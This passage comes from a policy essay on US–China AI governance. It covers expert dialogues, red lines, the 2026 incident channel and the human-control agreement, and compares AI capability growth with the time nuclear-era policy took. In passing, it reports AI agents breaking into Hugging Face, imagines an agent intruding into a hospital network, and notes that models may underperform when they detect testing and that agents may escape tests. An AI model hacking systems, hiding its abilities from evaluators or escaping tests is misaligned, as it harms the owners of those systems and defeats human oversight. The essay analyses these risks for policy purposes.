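The red lines' effect on governments is harder to trace. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organizers reported that the officials in Beijing, whom they did not name, "expressed enthusiasm", which could have been politeness. The organizers describe no comparable meeting with officials in Washington. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the first two statements, so the scientists reached at least one international body, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

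Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, remembered a cooler reception in Beijing. He said Chinese officials found American concerns about misaligned AI and loss of control "a bit abstract", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Sullivan and the scientists may have met different officials, or the same officials may have been more agreeable to visiting Turing Award winners than to a government they were bargaining with.

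Good relations among experts and nearly five years of private talks did not ensure that the American and Chinese governments came to their first official AI talks, in May 2024, to discuss the same thing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit the Brookings dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for the official talks. But the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

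Edelman makes a more modest claim for Track II in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says that outside experts can develop ideas that officials are too busy to work on, and that governments can use the results while keeping "total deniability". Deniability makes the talks safer for governments, but it hides the experts' influence, because an official who borrows an idea has no reason to say where it came from.

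### Compared with the scientists of the 1960s

| Condition | Soviet and American scientists | AI networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Weapons scientists and a former presidential science adviser | Turing Award winners, company researchers and former senior officials |
| Repetition | The smaller study group lapsed for about three years | 14 rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks in under seven years |
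| Access to leaders | Soviet military officials listened in the room | Briefings for unnamed Chinese officials; former officials on the American side |
| Checkable claims | Either side could calculate how many warheads would get through | Few agreed measurements, and limited access to the leading models |

The AI networks' greatest advantage is that they keep meeting. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met during the two years after May 2024 when their governments held no official AI talks, a gap that Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) calls remarkable given the pace of AI development. The Vietnam War stopped the scientists' study group from meeting, whereas the AI experts continued through a pandemic, new sanctions and two changes of American president.

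Access is harder to judge because the AI briefings have no published attendee list comparable to the one from Moscow in 1967. It is also unclear which officials the scientists should try to persuade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government yet has an arrangement that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security. In 1967 Shchukin sat on the commission that coordinated Soviet weapons programs, so he at least knew which institution he needed to convince.

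The AI researcher networks are weakest at offering claims that others can check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. Researchers can try to work out what an AI model is doing by examining its internal structure, but these methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

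The red lines are hard to apply because nobody has defined when an AI system has gained power "unduly", or how large the losses from a cyberattack must be to count as "serious". After the break-in at Hugging Face, a signatory could argue that the agents had crossed the line on cyberattacks, and OpenAI could reply that the damage was too small. IDAIS had called for ways to make the lines measurable before anyone was likely to cross them. More than two years later, the Singapore Consensus still listed "clear, operationalizable red lines" as a research priority.

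The Chinese models that anyone can download are a partial exception. American researchers can test them directly, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation that found one of them, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese scientists could repeat such a test without American help, but they cannot examine closed American models in the same way.

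### Employers, secrets and sanctions

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies. An Anthropic researcher and Zhipu's chief scientist both signed the Venice statement, which gave it some weight in their industry but did not commit either company to it. American companies find it difficult to open their work even to one another, and an arrangement between an American and a Chinese company would be harder. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close in 2026 to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models but did not reach a deal.

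*Topics for Track IIs*, published by the Washington policy institute IAPS, warns that experts might accidentally reveal their country's AI capabilities, which officials may want to keep confidential. Rathjens ran into Soviet secrecy about the Tallinn line, but he could describe what American satellites might be able to count. An AI researcher who wants to prove that a model is dangerous may have to explain what it can do, which could help a rival build a similar one.

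Commercial disputes have also become security disputes. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models to train their own, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. One of the firms, Alibaba, had a contributor at the Singapore meeting that May. A researcher there could easily worry that an innocent technical question would look like an attempt to copy a product.

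American sanctions can also keep Chinese scientists out of ordinary research meetings. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reported that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, refused papers from some Chinese scholars in 2026 because of sanctions, and that a national Chinese science association and several other groups then stayed away. CoinGeek mainly covers cryptocurrency, so the report deserves some caution. If it is right, the restrictions are damaging the informal contacts through which organizers of private dialogues usually find participants. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have held their in-person meetings in third countries, which presumably avoids some visa problems and suspicion.

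It is also hard to know how freely the Chinese participants can speak. Xiao has argued that think tanks should do preparatory work when governments are not ready to talk, so she evidently has some room to work ahead of official policy. But in her essay before the Beijing summit, she told Washington to change its mindset and made no similar demand of Beijing. She may sincerely believe that Washington is the main obstacle. Ryan Hass, an American participant who once worked on China policy in government, publicly called the Biden administration's 2024 talks "shambolic". If a Chinese participant criticized Beijing's delegation as openly, Americans would have more reason to trust that participant's other statements.

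The physicists' argument against missile defense reached Moscow through a few conferences, letters and articles. Now IDAIS posts its statements in English and Chinese, and anyone in Beijing can read an American technical paper the day it appears. Scientists therefore have less need to meet to pass on an idea, but they still need to find out whether the other country's experts believe it.

Colleagues abroad can also read what a participant publishes for an audience at home. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown to improve safety, but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". A Chinese scientist could agree with everything Amodei wrote about the technology and still conclude that the slowdown was meant to keep China behind. Soviet officials had the same suspicion about the American offers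 on missiles.

### Whether AI researchers form an epistemic community

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI researchers had recognized expertise, shared causal beliefs and ways of judging evidence, and common policy aims. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a letter of concern about autonomous weapons. In 2018, around 3,000 Google employees opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and Google did not renew the contract. The employees could threaten to leave for a competitor, an option few Soviet weapons scientists had.

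Belfield used a list of conditions that help expert communities persuade governments. They do better when an issue is uncertain and prominent, when they can reach decision-makers, when respected data exist, when they get involved early, and when they are more united than their opponents. He thought AI researchers met these conditions but might not stay united, especially about working with the military. He was right to doubt this, since by 2026 Fujimoto and Benz could list several partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies. The victory over Project Maven had not settled whether to work with the military, even within the industry.

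Belfield was also describing researchers in American and European laboratories. To play the role that Adler gave the arms control school, the community would have to include Chinese researchers, or at least convince them. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance scholar, argued in 2019 that organized groups of experts can catalyze arms control for military AI, as they had for nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz go further and want AI researchers to take a leading role, but they concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, because governments are still working out how they want to use AI. They suggest confidence-building measures, such as openness about military AI research, as another approach.

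AI researchers partly meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Many want governments to take the risks seriously, and the Singapore Consensus shows that specialists from rival companies can agree on what to study. They agree less about causes. American experts in the Brookings dialogue have taken AGI more seriously than their Chinese counterparts. Dong Ting of Tsinghua attributes this partly to a Chinese view of intelligence as something people build up through experience and never complete, and partly to Chinese companies' interest in practical products. The division does not simply follow nationality, though. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert in the same dialogue, points out that Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known researchers in the West, disagree about whether today's large models can lead to AGI.

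Researchers also lack an accepted test for deciding who is right. A model may show less than its full ability when it detects that it is being tested, so two experts can run the same evaluation and draw different conclusions about the danger. Researchers disagree about policy too, and the Singapore contributors reached broad agreement partly by leaving it out. The IDAIS signatories addressed policy, but the organizers chose whom to invite, so their agreement is weak evidence of what researchers who did not attend think.

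The arms control school was also divided, but its factions could all support a limit on interceptors. AI researchers who disagree about AGI could likewise all support keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, or warning the other government about a dangerous accident. The experts' ideas that have made the most progress with the two governments so far are also ones that researchers can support without agreeing about AGI. A proposal to slow the development of advanced AI would require researchers to agree on how dangerous it is likely to become, and they are far from agreeing.

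## What Washington and Beijing have accepted about AI risk

Since 2023, the American and Chinese governments have acknowledged the danger of AI several times, even though scientists are still arguing about it. They have agreed in writing that advanced AI could do great harm and that they should warn each other about accidents. The evidence for a more ambitious agreement, on AI in military decisions, consists of spoken remarks by American officials.

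### From Bletchley to the incident channel

At Bletchley in November 2023, both governments signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration did not commit them to any particular measure. Their first official AI talks followed in Geneva in May 2024, but the two sides came with different agendas and held no more talks for two years. In November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

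President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw uncertain promise in the new consultation channels the two governments announced. Around the same time, Trump's science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

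Reuters reported on 21 July that the governments were planning an AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). OpenAI had concluded only a day earlier that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so the attack is unlikely to have prompted the dialogue, though it may have influenced the later plan for an incident channel. Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, though that was only four days before the Reuters report.

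The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, after several about trade. Both men can reach their presidents, which is useful. But because they also negotiate trade, either could offer cooperation on AI safety in return for a concession on tariffs or chips.

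At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments published what they had agreed. The White House announced a communication channel for "Super Intelligence (SI)" incidents and an "SI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. China's State Council published nearly the same sentences a day later, with "AI" wherever the White House had written "SI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts. The incident channel is the best documented of their recent commitments, because each government published it in its own statement. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

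The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI instead of AI, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's announcement, carried in state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still used the term AI.

Trump also described China's position in a way that Xi's words do not support. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. At the White House, Xi told him that their countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. The two positions are not strictly incompatible, since Beijing may not want new international rules either, but Xi was asking for more than leaving SI as it is.

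### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" in the next round, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". These expectations were more specific than anything in the September texts, but they were only one side's.

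Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions. It attributes the remarks on AI only to Xi, and the remarks it reports from Trump are about bilateral relations and Taiwan. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

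The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into an agreement about armed forces.

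Bessent's wording varied too. His first sentence covered "any military decisions", but he then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Suppose a commander approves an attack by 200 drones and software then chooses every target. The attack would comply with the last version because a human launched the operation, but it might break the agreement 200 times under the first.

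Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the meeting, raises the same question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation. It also points out that Bessent was describing a broader version of what Biden and Xi had agreed about nuclear weapons. The broader version is harder to apply because an army at war makes thousands of smaller decisions a day, whereas the decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and leaders already reserve it for themselves. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

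A strict requirement that humans make the decisions would slow both armies down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He also warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The machine would then effectively be making the decisions, even with a human involved in each one.

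The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### A shared vocabulary

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is tied to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed a shared vocabulary of risk. The two governments would benefit from one, as the September and November texts show. They have not settled on a name for the technology, and they have agreed to report "incidents" without publishing a definition.

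The missing definition of "incident" could matter in a fairly ordinary case. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into a Chinese hospital's computers, looks around and leaves without taking anything. The company might record a failed test, while the hospital would probably record a foreign cyberattack. If American officials thought an incident had to cause damage, they would not report it, and Chinese officials who found the intrusion themselves would conclude that Washington had hidden it.

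"Superintelligence" (SI) usually means a machine far more capable than any person, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. A Chinese official could therefore read a promise to report SI incidents as covering only systems that do not exist yet.

A shared vocabulary is also easy to accept, because it does not require anyone to give up a weapon or a product. The unofficial glossary that American and Chinese experts built gives officials a starting point. Still, two governments can agree on what "loss of control" means and disagree about how likely it is. The five nuclear powers spent years on their glossary, and a government that wanted to delay could spend years on this one too.

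In the 2026 Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This overlaps with Bessent's plan to compare testing practices but is more demanding, because comparing practices leaves companies free to ignore them.

### What an incident channel could do

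American analysts mostly expect modest benefits from the incident channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Paul Triolo told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. The governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and he thinks they would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

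The reporting threshold is hard to set. If it is too low, minor reports will obscure the serious ones, a risk the KGB also ran with RYAN. If it is too high, the channel may go unused for years, and nobody will know how to interpret the first message.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel suits accidents better, since a government that has ordered an attack will not announce it. A government could still use the channel to deny responsibility for an attack by criminals, but the other side would have to decide whether to believe the denial. Sisson also thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly.

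Prompt warnings may be hard to achieve. Bessent wanted either side to be able to send them about its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), but by mid-November neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government also can't report what its companies haven't yet discovered. While OpenAI was still tracing the Hugging Face attack, an American official would have had little to tell Beijing.

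Like researchers in private talks, officials who send a warning risk revealing what a model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still expects talks to help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees those risks and what it can do about them at home. The two governments could at least learn from it whether they are worried about the same things.

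### What the two governments have done

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rules cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, and they could have a large effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

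The chip controls are ambiguous evidence about American beliefs, because officials would have a reason to keep advanced AI from a rival whether they thought it was dangerous or only wanted to stay ahead. The timing had other causes too, since the rules followed the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections and spying allegations surrounding Nvidia, the American chip company. Chinese officials could see an American proposal to cooperate on safety, made in the same month as new chip controls, as an attempt to preserve a lead, much as Kosygin saw the American offers on missiles.

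Trump's statements are hard to reconcile. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning about stifling innovation with Xi's call for human control. But *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he afterward told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and announced "joint guardrails" at the White House. He may have meant that each country should make a few rules of its own, but his administration had not yet announced any such rules.

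At home, Trump has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so it cannot force companies to report accidents they would rather hide, and the incident channel depends on those reports. The next day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Humans could still make the important decisions in such a command, but Congress has not passed the two bills on human responsibility for military AI that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June.

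China regulates its companies more readily than the United States does. Its rules on AI services that imitate people took effect in July, and the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing products. So Beijing could probably make companies report AI incidents if it wanted to. But rules on services that imitate people are weak evidence that officials worry about losing control of AI.

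China is also investing to reduce its dependence on American technology. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under license, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, though as an official defending export controls he has an interest in saying so. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect tighter controls to push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

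Beijing's immediate response to the chip controls was restrained. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need. According to The Straits Times, Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027. An AI dialogue helps keep relations stable even if nobody in Beijing expects it to make AI safer.

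### Whether either government has learned

Neither government has given up a goal because of AI risk, so any learning so far is simple learning, in which a government changes its means but keeps its goals. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The five tests for distinguishing learning from tactical adaptation give few firm results.

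| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change continue when pressure eases? | Not yet known, because AI incidents and calls for regulation continue | Not yet known, because the chip controls give Beijing a reason to seem cooperative |
| Do private records show the new belief? | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Did the change cost the leader something? | Not so far | Not so far |
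| Did budgets and forces change? | The military is expanding its use of autonomous systems | Civilian rules have changed, but military practice is largely secret |
| Did the change outlast the leader? | Human control did, but Biden's talks lapsed | Not yet known, because Xi has led China throughout |

The American result on the last test is the most encouraging. Trump has discarded many of Biden's policies, but his administration claims to have extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other military decisions. However, nobody has defined what would violate that principle, which makes it easy to keep.

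Jake Sullivan's recollection that Chinese officials found loss of control "a bit abstract" provides a little evidence on the second test. Xi now talks about human control at summit after summit, so Chinese thinking may have changed since Sullivan's time in office. "Human control" is broad enough, though, to cover runaway systems, autonomous weapons and companies that the Communist Party does not supervise closely enough. Memoranda from Chinese ministries would show which of these Xi's officials had in mind, but historians are unlikely to see them for decades.

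Bessent's interview gives some evidence about what Levy calls diagnostic learning on the American side. He said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But four months earlier, agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Bessent may have been thinking only of deliberate attacks by criminals or foreign governments. If he meant the claim literally, he had accepted that AI is dangerous but not that American AI is, and an official with that view would expect the incident channel to carry warnings mainly in one direction.

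The channel could eventually provide a better test than any of the statements. A government that used it to report a serious failure by one of its own companies, before the other side had noticed, would embarrass itself and perhaps reveal a weakness, so the report would be good evidence that it took the danger seriously. The two governments would probably keep the report secret, however, so outsiders might not find out for a long time.

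## Whether governments could learn about AI fast enough

Historians can wait decades to read the files of Chinese ministries, but officials who have to decide what to do about AI probably can't wait that long, because the systems they are trying to understand keep changing.

### The lag against the pace of AI

Researchers usually measure that change by the time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is their estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. The UN panel cited an estimate that the time horizon doubles every four to seven months.

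If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 33,000-fold (15 doublings) in five years, the time between Glassboro and the ABM Treaty. It would grow fourfold (two doublings) in eight months, the time between the Cuban missile crisis and the hotline agreement. If it doubled every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold (8.6 doublings) in five years. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

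| Nuclear lag | Length | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban crisis to hotline agreement | 8 months | 5-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| RAND's basing study to the Air Force's change of plan | 2.5 years | 320-fold | 180-fold | 20-fold |
| RAND's warning about unauthorized detonation to Kennedy's locks | 4 years | 10,000-fold | 4,100-fold | 120-fold |
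| Glassboro to ABM Treaty | 5 years | 100,000-fold | 33,000-fold | 380-fold |

These figures illustrate how much could change during a lag, but they are not forecasts. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Thirty-three thousand working weeks is roughly 650 years, which is too long to time a person on a task. With a seven-month doubling time, models would reach tasks that take a person less than eight years over the same five years.

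The estimated doubling time also depends on the test. In January METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over five years, the shorter doubling time would mean growth of about 16,000-fold instead of about 2,100-fold. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. METR added longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still described the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

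Doublings are also not all equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Real work is also messier than a test. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, in October OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, without anyone stepping in. The assignments they complete half the time are therefore closer to three hours long than to a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such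 data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do, and by a growing margin. He is probably right that they overstate it. But in March the two shares were only 23 and 13 percent, so OpenAI's agents are improving quickly at real work too.

### How much time officials may have

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts considerably in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponded to an automated coder.

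In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that by November their whole team thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define such a researcher roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

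The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would help as much as the team now inferred.

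The team's own methods still give central dates more than a year apart, from February 2027 to mid-2028. Others who take the danger seriously also disagree with the team. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that view an outlier and reports that most people in the AI safety community expect such dangers in a few years. Someone who agrees with Naam could reasonably expect to have much longer.

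Forecasts have been both too low and too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster recalls guessing that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. If Faisal's report is right, it reached about 40 in November. Steven Miller recounts in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?* that by 1960, U.S. officials feared as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within five to fifteen years. Only nine have them today. That fear may have helped limit their spread, since it gave both superpowers a reason to negotiate the non-proliferation treaty. An AI forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown could likewise prove wrong if it persuades governments to slow development.

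An official who takes this whole range seriously has between a few months and many years. Even a lag as short as the hotline's that began in December 2026 would end in August 2027, after the earliest of the AI Futures Project's central dates.

### Where the time goes

An idea passes through four stages before rival governments act on it together. Someone works it out, one government accepts it, the rival accepts it, and the two agree on what to do.

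| Stage | Nuclear example | What could shorten it for AI | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the idea | Months, for Brodie's first draft on deterrence | Open research and shared tests | Claims that nobody can yet check |
| Reaching one government | About two and a half years, for the bomber bases | Experts in government, demonstrations, exercises | Company secrets and competing priorities |
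| Reaching the rival | More than three years before Soviet scientists would study ABM limits | Private talks and results that both sides can reproduce | Suspicion about motives |
| Agreeing | Nearly four years, from Kosygin's agreement to talk to the ABM Treaty | Texts and inspection methods prepared in advance | Elections, other disputes and verification |

Even if Moscow had accepted the case for an ABM ban when Jack Ruina made it in 1964, the two governments would still have needed 47 months to sign a treaty, assuming that reaching agreement took as long as it later did. At four months per doubling, that is almost 12 doublings, or about 3,400-fold growth.

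Expert networks can probably help most with getting an idea into one government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a Washington meeting that February of more than 60 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and national security. They observed that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers often don't know enough about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave in a crisis. Several speakers called this a translation problem, and regular meetings between the two groups are an obvious remedy.

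Networks can also carry ideas to the rival, but some ideas are harder to share than others. Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, as summarized by Hatz, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A general warning that AI agents may escape a test could therefore reach Beijing quickly, while a method for preventing escapes might not, especially if explaining the method revealed how the agents worked.

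Experts can have the technical part of an agreement ready, even though they can't make two leaders want one. Mauricio Baker thinks the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on computer chips and experts developed the methods early. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, though, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. The work would have to start before officials asked for it, whereas in the test-ban talks, governments paid for seismology research only after they had started arguing about the seismology.

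The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that speed in the earlier stages can achieve little. Soon after the Second World War, the United States proposed that an international body control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The idea had gone from scientists to the American government and then to the Soviet government within a few years. Soviet leaders understood the proposal well enough to see what they would lose by it, and according to Boudreaux and colleagues, they rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other historians whom Hatz cites also blame secrecy and American domestic politics for the plan's failure.

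### Why officials might learn faster this time

People thinking about AI can borrow concepts that nuclear strategists had to invent. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country would hesitate to seek dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needed. Borrowing saves years, but conclusions drawn from nuclear weapons can be wrong for AI. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when both sides can safely wait. A government relying on sabotage might have good reason not to wait, because it would have to act before its rival succeeded.

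AI is also easier to demonstrate than a nuclear war. A minister can watch an AI agent look for weaknesses in a copy of her department's network, then ask someone she trusts to repeat the test. Nobody could show Kosygin a missile defense failing against a real attack. In November, one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Mathematicians in Beijing can check a published proof as well as those in Washington. Officials would learn from a correct proof what AI can do, but very little about whether anyone can control it.

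Governments may also get warnings that don't kill anyone. The Indian Express reports that after the hacking incidents of 2026, Dario Amodei called for the leading AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Evidence also spreads quickly. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report, while the president's advisory board took more than six years to report on Able Archer.

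### Why they might not

The most influential evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Even people who could read all of it could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

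OpenAI published richer data the same month and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress, according to Mother Jones. The two companies may really differ, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Officials can cite METR to justify acting or OpenAI to justify waiting.

Commercial interests make this harder to resolve. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a company, and arguably for everyone else, but the removal leaves governments relying on conclusions they can't check. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to investigate them. One co-author of its report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. RAND's analysts also depended on their client, the Air Force, for information, but the Air Force was at least part of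 the government that had to decide.

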